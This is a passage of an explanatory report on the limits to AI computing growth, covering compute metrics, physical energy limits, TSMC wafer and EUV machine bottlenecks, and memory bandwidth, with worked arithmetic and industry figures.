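# Chip supply, cooling, capital and policy as limits on the growth of AI computing

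## How AI computing capacity is built and measured

AI computing capacity, or compute, is the processing power that companies and researchers use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Training sets the billions of numbers inside a model by passing large amounts of data through it. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Both consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions, nearly all of which happen on accelerators, chips specialised for that arithmetic. Operators install these chips in data centres by the tens or hundreds of thousands.

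The world's stock of accelerators has recently multiplied by 2.5 to 3 each year, and most of the large AI companies would buy more chips if they could get them. People who follow the industry disagree about what will slow this growth first. Some point to chip and memory factories, and others to electricity and building sites, money, or governments. Judging these views requires knowing how computing capacity is built and measured.

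### From wafer to paying customer

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most AI accelerators. All but Huawei send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) for manufacture. Nearly the entire world supply passes through TSMC, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on chips, data centres and AI models. Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain because American export controls restrict its access to TSMC.

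TSMC builds transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. It prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV lithography), using machines made only by ASML in the Netherlands. TSMC then cuts the finished wafer into separate processors, or logic dies.

AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor, because the logic die would otherwise be idle much of the time for lack of data. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply HBM, which is the most expensive component of the finished accelerator. TSMC joins the stacks and the die in a single package, a step called advanced packaging, using a method it calls CoWoS.

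Epoch AI estimates that four large chip designers spent roughly $53 billion in 2025 on the dies, packaging, memory and boards that make up accelerators. That sum excludes everything else needed to put the chips to work. Manufacturers must mount the accelerators in servers with ordinary processors, connect the servers through network switches, and stack them in racks. The racks need cooling equipment and a building with a grid connection or its own generators. Buyers can receive chips well before any of this is ready.

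The owner of a data centre pays for the buildings and servers up front and records the spending as capital expenditure (capex), the category for long-lived assets. The largest owners, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts their combined capex at $230 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. The companies that develop the most capable models, known as frontier labs, often rent computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly gets most of its compute through long-term cloud contracts. The labs pay the rent with revenue from subscribers and business customers or with money raised from investors, and this funding is what justifies ordering more wafers.

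### Operations, H100-equivalents and watts

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one multiplication or addition on numbers with a decimal point. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the size of a training run in total FLOP. Nvidia rates its H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 700 watts. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses these specifications as its reference point. A 16-bit number is stored in 16 binary digits. As a rough rule, a chip works twice as fast on numbers half as long, so an H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second.

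AI chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e) before adding them up. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments since 2022, divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

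Peak speed is a theoretical specification that leaves out memory. This matters most for inference on long tasks, where a chip must move a lot of stored text for every word it produces. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated how many such requests the world's chips could serve at once, and found that this capacity grew 4.6 times in a year in which 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. However, according to a Russian press report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), when Epoch checked its model of Nvidia's GB300 against a real AI model, Kimi K3, actual throughput was about half the calculated value. H100e remains the common unit, but measuring how many users the industry can serve would give a much higher growth rate for the same chips.

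An H100's 700-watt rating covers only the chip. IT power is what all the computing equipment draws, including servers and network switches. Site power adds cooling and electrical losses. In its sales database, Epoch AI puts site power at roughly twice the chips' rated power. Elsewhere it uses a factor of 2.5 and arrives at about 30 gigawatts for all the chips sold as of 2025. A gigawatt of H100s could therefore mean 1.4 million chips if the gigawatt refers to the chips' rated power, or between 570,000 and 710,000 if it refers to site power.

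### Stock, additions, one lab and one training run

Claims about how fast "AI compute" grows each year refer to at least four different quantities. Their growth rates differ by a factor of two, so the gap between them widens quickly.

| Quantity | Growth | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock: all AI chips sold so far, in 8-bit compute | 2.6× | year to mid-2026 | Li |
| Additions: compute of the chips sold each quarter | about 2.5× a year | since 2024 | Epoch AI |
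| Compute available to one lab, OpenAI | about 4× a year | 2024 and 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Compute of a single frontier training run for a language model | about 5× a year | since 2020 | Epoch AI |

Newly added capacity matters most for the question of what factories and power stations can supply. In the latest estimate, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Juniewicz and You find that additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its July quarter.

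Many people still quote Epoch AI's earlier figure of 3.3 times a year, a doubling every seven months. It is compatible with the newer figure of 2.5 times because it covers the whole period since 2022, including the surge in 2023. Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the earlier figure is the slope of a trend through quarterly sales. The entries in Epoch's table add up to about 91,000 H100e sold in the last quarter of 2022 and about 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023, a rise of 5.9 times. Changes in coverage may also have raised the earlier figure a little. Entries for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin only in 2024 and make up a quarter of the total in the first quarter of that year, so part of the jump at that point comes from counting more companies. Over four years, growth of 3.3 times a year multiplies annual output by almost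 120, and growth of 2.5 times by 39.

Better chips account for only part of the 2.5-fold annual growth. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar doubles about every two and a half years and energy efficiency about every 2.7 years, so each improves by a factor of roughly 1.3 a year. The rest has to come from installing more hardware. On these figures, both the money spent on new chips and the electricity needed to run them must grow by a factor of about 1.9 a year to keep the additions on trend.

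The stock follows the additions with a delay. Suppose an industry delivers 1 unit of compute in its first year, 6 in the second, and 2.5 times more in each year after that, so 15 and then 37.5. The stock at the end of each year is 1, 7, 22 and 59.5 units, and it grows 7 times, then 3.1 times, then 2.7 times. It is still growing faster than the additions two years after the boom ended. Real data look much the same. In 2025, by the estimate of Epoch AI, the world stock tripled while newly installed compute rose 2.7 times, and in the year to mid-2026 the growth of the stock was down to 2.6. (An older figure of 2.3 times a year, from Epoch AI, covers Nvidia's chips only, since 2019.)

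A single lab's computing capacity can grow faster than the industry's if the lab takes a larger share of the total. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The power supplying it rose from 0.2 to 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts over the same period, so most of the growth came from additional power and a smaller part from better hardware.

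The compute used in a training run can grow even faster, at least for a while, because a lab can devote more of its chips to one run or let the run last longer. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites an Epoch analysis that attributes about 40% of past growth in training compute to more chips, 33% to longer runs and 27% to better chips. The growth rate also depends on which models are counted. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that training compute for notable models of every kind has grown 4.1 times a year since 2010. Someone who used the fivefold annual growth of the largest runs to forecast chip demand would expect output to grow 625-fold in four years instead of 39-fold.

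### A one-gigawatt site

A data centre of about one gigawatt is a convenient unit for measuring AI computing capacity. One real example is Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which is used by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that the site has computing power of roughly 700,000 H100e, a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and a capital cost of $35 billion. These estimates fit the spring of 2026. Epoch AI's dated series lists 690,000 H100e in March of that year, with expansion to 1.7 million planned for 2028. Larger sites have since overtaken it. Scaled to exactly one gigawatt, the site would have about 640,000 H100e and cost about $32 billion.

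H100-equivalents measure computing capacity, not the number of chips. Epoch's sales table counts each Trainium2, an accelerator designed by Amazon, as 0.67 of an H100 and lists its power draw as 500 watts. If New Carlisle held only Trainium2 chips, it would need slightly more than a million of them to reach its total in H100-equivalents. Their combined rating would be about 520 megawatts, and doubling that to account for servers, cooling and losses gives 1.04 gigawatts, close to Epoch's estimate of the site's power.

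A gigawatt also supports more compute as chips improve. By the rounded figures above, OpenAI's fleet had about 500,000 H100e per gigawatt at the end of 2023 and about 900,000 at the end of 2025. A gigawatt site that opens in 2028 will presumably hold even more, which will require newer chips and more advanced memory.

At 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each, New Carlisle's 700,000 H100e have a peak speed of 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. New Carlisle would finish that run in four days at peak speed, but real runs fall well short of the peak. At one third of peak speed, it would take about twelve days, or twice that if the developers used 16-bit arithmetic throughout.

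Even a site of this size holds a modest share of the chips the industry now ships. Broadcom, Google's partner in producing its TPU chips, delivered 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to a data insight listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. That is enough to equip nearly three sites the size of New Carlisle.

### How far away the physical limits are

Physics sets a minimum on the energy needed for computing. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, calculated this minimum in 1961 for the simplest case, erasing one bit.

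A bit that may be 0 or 1 with equal probability has two possible states, and its entropy is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. After erasure the bit is certainly 0, there is one possible state, and the entropy is zero. The second law of thermodynamics forbids total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least the k ln 2 that the bit has lost. They gain it as heat. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, and therefore Q/T ≥ k ln 2. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin:

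Q ≥ kT ln 2 = (1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K) × (300 K) × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

An H100 drawing 700 watts for 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second spends about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules on each, roughly 250 million times the Landauer bound for erasing one bit. This ratio greatly overstates how much efficiency could improve, because a chip must form many intermediate results to multiply two numbers, and it discards most of them. Ho and colleagues start from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers. It needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in any one operation, so the minimum is about 30 switching events. Control circuits and other overheads could raise that to 3,000. The count grows with the square of the numbers' length, so a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as many, between about 500 and 50,000. If each switching event erases one bit, the H100 uses between 5,000 and 500,000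 times the minimum energy for a 16-bit operation.

Today's technology will hit a limit sooner than that. Practically all current processors use CMOS transistors (the letters stand for complementary metal-oxide semiconductor), and these lose nearly all the energy of each switch as heat. They also need a safety margin, since a switch that operated near the Landauer bound would flip at random from thermal noise. Ho and colleagues allow between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. (Their paper prints the bound itself as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the factor ln 2, but the ranges are so wide that the slip hardly matters.)

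Wires cost energy as well, often more than the transistors do. Each one has to be charged to carry a signal, and the energy per FLOP is:

E = capacitance per metre × average wire length × number of wires × voltage²

Chipmakers have barely reduced the first term in fifteen years. Shorter wires and lower voltages can still bring the total down, but Ho and colleagues doubt that complex circuits would work reliably below about 0.1 volts. They repeatedly drew random values for every term from plausible ranges, and added the energy used by wires to the energy used by switches. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, or 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations. An H100 achieves 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, which leaves room for about a 200-fold improvement. One standard deviation runs from roughly 40-fold to 1,000-fold. The estimate excludes designs that recover the energy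 of each switch, and computing with light or analogue signals.

At the historical pace of one doubling every 2.7 years, a 200-fold gain would take about two decades from the H100's release in 2022. A one-gigawatt site now holds 640,000 H100e and would hold about 130 million at the CMOS limit. This physical limit may well matter in the 2040s, but it cannot explain a slowdown in the 2020s.

### Why the scarcest input sets the total

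If physics leaves that much room, the nearer limits must lie in the supply chain, and the steps of that chain depend on one another. A logic die without memory is useless, and so is a finished accelerator without electricity. Economists describe such cases with a minimum rule:

output = the smallest of (supply of each input ÷ amount needed per unit)

Take an invented industry that wants to install as many accelerators as it can in one quarter.

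| Input | Supply | Needed per accelerator | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Packaging slots | 90,000 | 1 | 90,000 |
| Memory stacks | 480,000 | 8 | 60,000 |
| Site power | 105 megawatts | 1.5 kilowatts | 70,000 |
| Money | $3.75 billion | $50,000 | 75,000 |

The industry can install 60,000 accelerators. Memory is the binding constraint, the input whose shortage sets total output, so doubling the supply of logic dies would add nothing. Raising the memory supply by half would provide enough for 90,000 accelerators, but output would rise only to 70,000, a gain of about 17%, because site power would then be the binding constraint.

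Differences in growth rates can also change which input is the bottleneck. If site power doubled over the next year while the supply of every other input tripled, there would be enough memory for 180,000 accelerators and enough dies, packaging and money for more than that, but only enough power for 140,000. Power would become the limit even though its supply had doubled. A forecast therefore requires the current supply of each input, how fast that supply can grow, and its lead time, which is the delay between ordering the input and having it in use. An input with a long lead time can remain the limit for years even when everyone is willing to pay for more.

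The industry is less rigid than the formula. Designers facing a memory shortage might build accelerators with six stacks instead of eight, which in the example would make the supply enough for 80,000 accelerators. Companies also hold inventories, and high prices discourage the least valuable uses. Money differs from the other inputs because over a few years it also buys more of them. Shortages also vary between companies. One may have chips in a warehouse but no grid connection while another has an empty hall with power but no chips, and a trade between them would raise output that same quarter without a new factory.

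## The case that chip manufacturing limits growth first

On TSMC's January 2026 earnings call, executives told analysts that the company's wafers were now the main bottleneck for AI and that the large cloud companies had planned their electricity five or six years earlier, according to StatementDog's summary, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, takes a similar view of the whole decade. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 podcast interview, he argues that electricity and data centres were the bottleneck for a time, but that the limit is now moving back to chips.

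Patel's argument rests on lead times. A data centre takes less than a year to build, and Amazon has built one in eight months, but a chip factory, or fab, takes two to three years. In the first years of the boom, the chip industry got around this delay by moving production from phones and PCs to AI. Patel thinks there is little production left to move, since Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix. He attributes the limit on growth in 2026 and 2027 to shortages of memory, wafers and fab space, and expects the supply of EUV machines to set the limit from 2028 or 2029.

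### Why output cannot rise quickly

An EUV machine drops tiny beads of tin and hits each one three times with a laser, until the tin gives off ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Curved mirrors guide the light through a mask, a stencil of the circuit, and onto the wafer. Mask and wafer race in opposite directions while the machine prints a field of 26 by 33 millimetres, then it moves on to the next field. A 3-nanometre wafer goes through about 70 rounds of printing, 20 of them with EUV, and each layer has to line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometres. (The "3 nanometres" in the name of the process is a label for a generation of technology. The finer processes have the lower numbers.)

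ASML cannot double its output just by hiring more people. Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors, about 18 per machine, and Patel guesses that it has fewer than a thousand specialists doing this work. The light source comes from San Diego and the stage that moves the mask comes from Connecticut, and more than ten thousand suppliers contribute to these parts. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on several planes and puts it together again, which takes many months. One machine costs $300 million to $400 million.

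ASML (2026) expects to supply about 65 standard EUV machines this year. It plans 30% more for 2027, or roughly 85, and is looking into another 30% for 2028, or roughly 110. A quarter earlier, it had planned at least 60 for this year and at least 80 for 2027, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Deliveries are keeping pace, with 17 machines in the third quarter (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). ASML still expects demand to exceed what it can build in 2027 and 2028. Patel had assumed about 70 machines this year, 80 next year and slightly more than 100 by 2030, so ASML may reach his 2030 figure two years early.

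The machines have to stand in a clean room, where the air is filtered to keep dust from ruining the wafers. TSMC has completed the building for its second fab in Arizona and is now installing the machines, but volume production will not start until the third quarter of 2027, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*. Thubron, in *TSMC CEO says it will be "a long time"*, notes that American fabs face further delays from environmental permits and a lack of workers.

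A new fab then has to reach a good yield, the share of chips that work. In the simplest model, defects fall on the wafer at random and a single one ruins a chip:

yield = e^(−chip area × defects per unit of area)

With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a phone chip of 1 square centimetre has no defects 90% of the time, and an accelerator die of 8 square centimetres only 45% of the time. Halving the defects raises the phone chip's yield to 95% and the accelerator's to 67%. Real yields are better, because designers can switch off a damaged part of a large die and sell the rest. But large dies are still more likely to have defects, which is why phone chips usually move to a new process before large AI dies. Volumes also take time to build up. TSMC began volume production of its 2-nanometre process in late 2025, and three quarters later the process brought in 8% of its wafer revenue.

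Packaging and testing are the last steps in manufacturing. Patel considers CoWoS packaging much simpler than making the chips, so TSMC can expand it sooner. But one bad part can ruin a whole package. If a package holds two processor dies and eight memory stacks, and each of the ten has a 1% chance of failing, about one package in ten fails, usually wasting nine good parts. Manufacturers therefore test the parts before joining them and test the package afterwards, and both steps need their own equipment.

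Fabs also need a steady supply of gases and chemicals. They use helium to cool wafers, and Qatar, one of the largest producers, ships it through the Strait of Hormuz. Disruption in the strait has strained the supply of chemicals for advanced chips, according to Financial Express' *AI demand could outstrip chip supply for ‘years’, TSMC CEO warns*, and TSMC had been monitoring its helium supply since March. TSMC's sales show no sign of lost output so far, with third-quarter revenue in dollars up 41% from a year earlier, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

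### The one-gigawatt site, worked backwards

Suppose a one-gigawatt site is to hold Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of accelerators. Patel estimates that the chips for it take about 55,000 wafers of the 3-nanometre process, 6,000 of the 5-nanometre process and 170,000 memory wafers. The 3-nanometre wafers alone need 55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million EUV exposures, and the other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. He assumes that one machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

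2,000,000 ÷ (75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 3.4 machines working for a year

Patel rounds this up to three and a half. He does not give a number of accelerators, but it can be roughly estimated. A Rubin package joins two processor dies, each close to the largest size an EUV machine can print in one field. Assuming a round two kilowatts per package and site power of twice the chips' rating, the site can power about 250,000 packages. The largest packages that TSMC makes in volume have five times the area of one field, or about 4,300 square millimetres, and twelve squares of that size fit on a round 300-millimetre wafer. If the Rubin packages are that size, the site would need about 21,000 packaging wafers.

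| Needed for one gigawatt of Rubin | Quantity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | about 250,000 | assumed 2 kilowatts each, doubled for the site |
| 3-nanometre wafers | 55,000 | Patel |
| 5-nanometre wafers | 6,000 | Patel |
| Memory wafers | 170,000 | Patel |
| Packaging wafers | about 21,000 | 12 packages per wafer, no failures |
| EUV machines for one year | 3.5 | Patel |

Patel's figure for 3-nanometre wafers looks high. About 60 dies of Rubin's size fit on a wafer, so 500,000 dies need 8,300 wafers if all of them work and 17,000 if half do. In the second case, the remaining 38,000 wafers would have to supply the site's ordinary processors, network switches and network cards, most of which Nvidia is also moving to 3 nanometres. That is a lot of silicon for supporting chips, and Patel gives no breakdown. If the true figure were half of his, a gigawatt would need about 2.5 EUV machines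 instead of 3.5.

Chipmakers already own 250 to 300 EUV machines, and Patel estimates that ASML's deliveries will bring the total to about 700 by 2030. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, 700 machines could make chips for 200 gigawatts of data centres a year if they made nothing else, which he concedes they will not. On the same basis, today's machines could make chips for 70 to 85 gigawatts a year. Patel estimates that the United States will add about 20 gigawatts this year. Even allowing for phones, PCs and the rest of the world, EUV machines are therefore unlikely to be the limit in 2026, and the shortage has to come from fabs, 3-nanometre lines or memory.

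To keep up with the trend in compute, the power used by newly installed chips would have to grow 1.9-fold a year, from 20 gigawatts to about 260 in 2030. By Patel's figures, the 700 EUV machines could not make enough chips to use that much power. His EUV limit would therefore allow four more years of rapid growth and end the present trend only around 2030.

That date depends heavily on how fast the machines work. ASML's quicker delivery plan adds little by itself, because most of the machines in use in 2030 will be from earlier years. If ASML built 110 machines a year from 2028 to 2030, the total would be 730 to 780 instead of 700. Faster machines could add more. ASML specifies its coming model at 260 wafers an hour and aims for about 330 by 2031, according to MarketBeat's summary. Machines in daily use fall well short of such ratings, but if the average rose from 75 wafers an hour to 110,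 the ceiling would rise from 200 gigawatts to almost 300. Patel says he left these improvements out for simplicity. Some of them also apply to older machines. In an interview about its results, ASML (2026) describes upgrades that are largely software and raise a customer's output at once.

### TSMC's shortage in 2026

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told shareholders in June that "it will be a long time before we can meet customer demand." Financial Express reports that even with its planned Arizona fabs, TSMC will be unable to fill all the orders from its main American customers, including Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. The same day, Wei told reporters that TSMC was "trying not to become the bottleneck" and called this year's growth "insane" (Wang (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). By September the company's estimate of the equipment it needed to buy had nearly doubled within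 two quarters, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Expansion Fails to Meet AI Demand* (2026), a short summary of a Taiwanese report. In October Wei said that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC was building.

TSMC has nearly 20 fabs under construction, including 13 in Taiwan for advanced chips and packaging and five or six elsewhere. It expects its 2-nanometre output to double in 2027. In October it added another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, but that fab is not due to start volume production until the first half of 2028, too late for customers who need more chips next year.

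Google seems to have run short of its own TPU chips in 2025. In Patel's account, which he calls partly a story pieced together from supply data, Google agreed to sell a large number of TPUs to Anthropic and then saw demand for its own AI products jump. It asked TSMC for more wafers, but TSMC had already sold all but perhaps 5 to 10% of its 2026 capacity. Google had to fill some of its data centres with chips from Nvidia, which had reserved capacity much earlier with orders it could not cancel.

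Rents for old chips also point to a shortage. Patel estimates that an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years. Newer chips do the same work for much less, so he reckons the H100's rent should fall from $2 an hour in 2024 towards $1 in 2026. Instead, AI labs have signed two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40. But renters are paying for chips that already have power and cooling, so high rents could equally reflect a lack of finished data centres. Patel also mentions data centre delays at Microsoft, Amazon, Google and several smaller providers.

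Orders are also an unreliable measure of demand. A buyer who expects to receive only part of an order has reason to ask for too much, and Patel says Apple has traditionally ordered about 10% more than it needed and cut back during the year. TSMC is not neutral either, because talk of a long shortage encourages customers to commit early. The strongest evidence is the non-cancellable orders customers have signed, because they lose money on those if the demand is not there.

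TSMC could ration its wafers by price but mostly does not. Reports of its intentions conflict. Morales (2026) reports in *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, 'It will be a long time'* that Wei promised shareholders stable prices, while Thubron quotes him as saying he would "like" to raise them, though less abruptly than some memory makers have. If prices stay below what buyers would pay, TSMC has to choose who gets the wafers, and ordering early can matter more than offering a high price.

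### Why TSMC builds less than its customers want

TSMC, not its customers, loses money on an empty fab. Suppose a fab costs $20 billion, which the owner writes off over five years at $4 billion a year. When full, it earns $10 billion a year before that charge, leaving a profit of $6 billion. It breaks even at 40% full and loses money below that. Opening the fab a year late costs the owner at most $6 billion in profit, and less if the customers wait, as they must when nobody else can make their chips.

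Patel puts the cost of a gigawatt site with Nvidia's newest chips at about $50 billion and the cost of the EUV machines needed to make those chips at $1.2 billion. The labs and cloud companies would therefore gain a lot from some spare chipmaking capacity. But the chipmakers would bear the loss if it stood idle, so it is rational for TSMC to build less than the whole industry would want.

TSMC is even more careful because chipmakers have several times built for a boom and then faced a slump. Patel says that TSMC would rather give scarce wafers to Amazon's ordinary processors than to its AI accelerators, because it expects steadier demand for the processors. Caution also adds up along the supply chain, since each company plans for a little less than its customer asks for. If Nvidia, TSMC and ASML each cut the figure by a tenth, ASML would build for about 73% of what the AI labs wanted.

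The worry about a slump is plausible. The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) quotes Zavier Wong, an analyst at the broker eToro, who says chipmakers would quickly feel it if the largest buyers slowed spending because of funding costs or because labs slowed the development of new models. In October TSMC raised its 2026 sales growth forecast to 44% but left its investment budget for the year at $60 billion to $64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

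Customers can take over part of the risk by paying in advance or by promising to buy a fixed amount. ASML reports that chipmakers are already signing long-term agreements with their own customers, which makes them willing to order machines years ahead. ASML already has nearly all of its EUV orders for 2027. Forecasts of TSMC's investment have also risen. 张 cites an average analyst estimate of $75 billion for 2027 and an estimate of $90 billion from the bank UBS. Customers can thus use money to overcome TSMC's caution, but a fab ordered today still won't come into use until 2028 or later.

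### The packaging shortage of 2023

In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that the shortage of AI chips came from a lack of CoWoS capacity. He said TSMC could meet about 80% of its customers' needs, and he expected relief in about 18 months, or by the spring of 2025.

In July 2026 TSMC still described packaging capacity as short, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Liu was right about the bottleneck but expected it to end too soon, so TSMC's record gives no reason to think the company exaggerates how long shortages will last.

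Yet the industry grew very fast throughout, and the sixfold rise in shipments came in the same year as Liu's warning. Packaging grew too. TSMC earned slightly more than 10% of its revenue from advanced packaging in 2025 and in January expected a share in the low teens for 2026. With 44% higher sales, that would make packaging revenue 1.6 to 1.9 times its 2025 level. Supply fell short for three years because demand grew even faster. Wei may well be right that TSMC cannot meet demand for a long time, but that does not imply that the growth of compute will slow.

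The packaging shortage may be a poor guide to a shortage of fabs, which would take longer to fix. TSMC could add packaging lines fairly quickly, and it had wafers to put through them because other products took a smaller share.

### Ways around the fabs

Other companies can also package chips. Intel offers a rival method called EMIB, and Wei concedes that competitors' offers are attractive on cost in some cases, though he says customers still prefer CoWoS (聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026)). TSMC welcomes the competition, because a customer who finds packaging elsewhere can buy more of its wafers. Packaging is therefore probably the easiest shortage in the supply chain to relieve, and once it is relieved, the supply of wafers limits how many chips can be made.

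Intel and Samsung also make advanced wafers. Intel now uses ASML's newest type of EUV machine in production, and Samsung makes a new Nvidia chip for inference. Patel guesses that if Taiwan's fabs were lost, Intel and Samsung could support 10 to 20 gigawatts a year by the end of the decade. That is as much as the United States is adding now, but much less than his figure of 200 gigawatts for the whole industry.

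TSMC could move more wafers from phone chips to AI chips. In the third quarter of 2026 it earned 68% of its revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, and 21% from smartphones. If revenue is roughly proportional to wafers, moving every phone wafer to high-performance computing would raise output for computing by about 31%. At the current trend, additions of AI compute grow by that much in three and a half months. Apple is moving its phone chips to the 2-nanometre process, which frees 3-nanometre lines for AI, but those lines can be freed only once.

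Older fabs could also add capacity. Patel's interviewer suggested making new AI chips on the 7-nanometre process, which does not depend on EUV. Patel does not rule this out if compute becomes valuable enough, but he objects that large models run on many chips at once and data moves more slowly between chips than within them. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and a tenth of that between racks. Each older chip has less computing power, so a model has to be spread over more of them, and the chips spend more time waiting for data.

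The strongest objection to Patel's argument rests on evidence he gives himself. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations use nearly the same manufacturing process. Yet he says Blackwell is about 20 times as fast when running the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 at 100 tokens (fragments of words) per second, although its peak speed is only two to three times as high. A Blackwell package has two large dies where Hopper has one, so the gain per die is roughly tenfold. Most of that gain came from faster links between chips and better design, neither of which requires more EUV exposures. It will be harder to repeat, and it is largest for this kind of inference. Still, the same number of wafers can do more useful work, and Patel's gigawatts measure only how much hardware the fabs can supply. Part of any further gain will have to come from memory, which already accounts for almost three quarters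 of the wafers in a Rubin site.

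## The case that memory limits growth first

The AI computing capacity added each year is about 2.5 times what was added the year before, while memory makers raise their output by only slightly more than 20% a year. The argument that memory will be the first limit starts from this gap. AI has grown despite the gap by using memory that would otherwise have gone into other products, and that can't continue indefinitely.

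### Why a fast chip waits for memory

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the accelerator reads from memory the model's weights (the numbers set in training) and the key-value cache, the stored context that saves it from reprocessing the whole conversation. *TileLens* (2026), a paper on memory systems for AI chips, notes that each weight is used only once per token, so how fast the model writes depends on how fast the memory can deliver data.

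Take a model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, which fill 70 gigabytes (GB). An H100 has 80 GB of memory and reads about 3,000 GB a second, according to Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, or 140 billion operations in all:

reading: 70 GB ÷ 3,000 GB per second ≈ 23 milliseconds

calculating: 140 × 10⁹ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵ per second) = 0.07 milliseconds

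The chip generates about 43 tokens a second and spends 0.3% of its time calculating. Its output would nearly double with twice the memory bandwidth but barely change with twice the arithmetic speed.

Operators waste less by serving several users at once, because one reading of the weights then produces a token for each of them. But each user's context needs its own memory. For a Llama model of this size, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Siddharth Patel and Singh, 2026) puts this at 1.3 GB for about 4,000 tokens and 43 GB for 128,000. The 10 GB left on the H100 can hold seven of the shorter contexts but none of the longer ones. Operators therefore spread a model over several chips, partly to get more memory.

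When a chip reads a prompt or trains on existing text, it processes many tokens together and uses each weight many times, so arithmetic is usually the limit. But developers now also train models on answers that the models generate themselves, which again means writing one token at a time. Arithmetic speed has long been growing faster than memory bandwidth. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2022, Nvidia's chips became 80 times as fast at 64-bit arithmetic, while their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold.

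### From memory chip to stack

HBM consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Manufacturers etch vertical channels through the wafer, fill them with metal and grind the wafer thin. They then bond eight or twelve of the dies on top of a base die, and the channels carry power and data up and down the stack. More than a thousand wires connect the stack to the processor, so it delivers a lot of data even though no single wire is especially fast. Space at the processor's edge is limited, so manufacturers add capacity by stacking more dies.

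Failures add up as they do in packaging. If 99% of bonds succeed, 92% of eight-layer stacks work and 89% of twelve-layer stacks.

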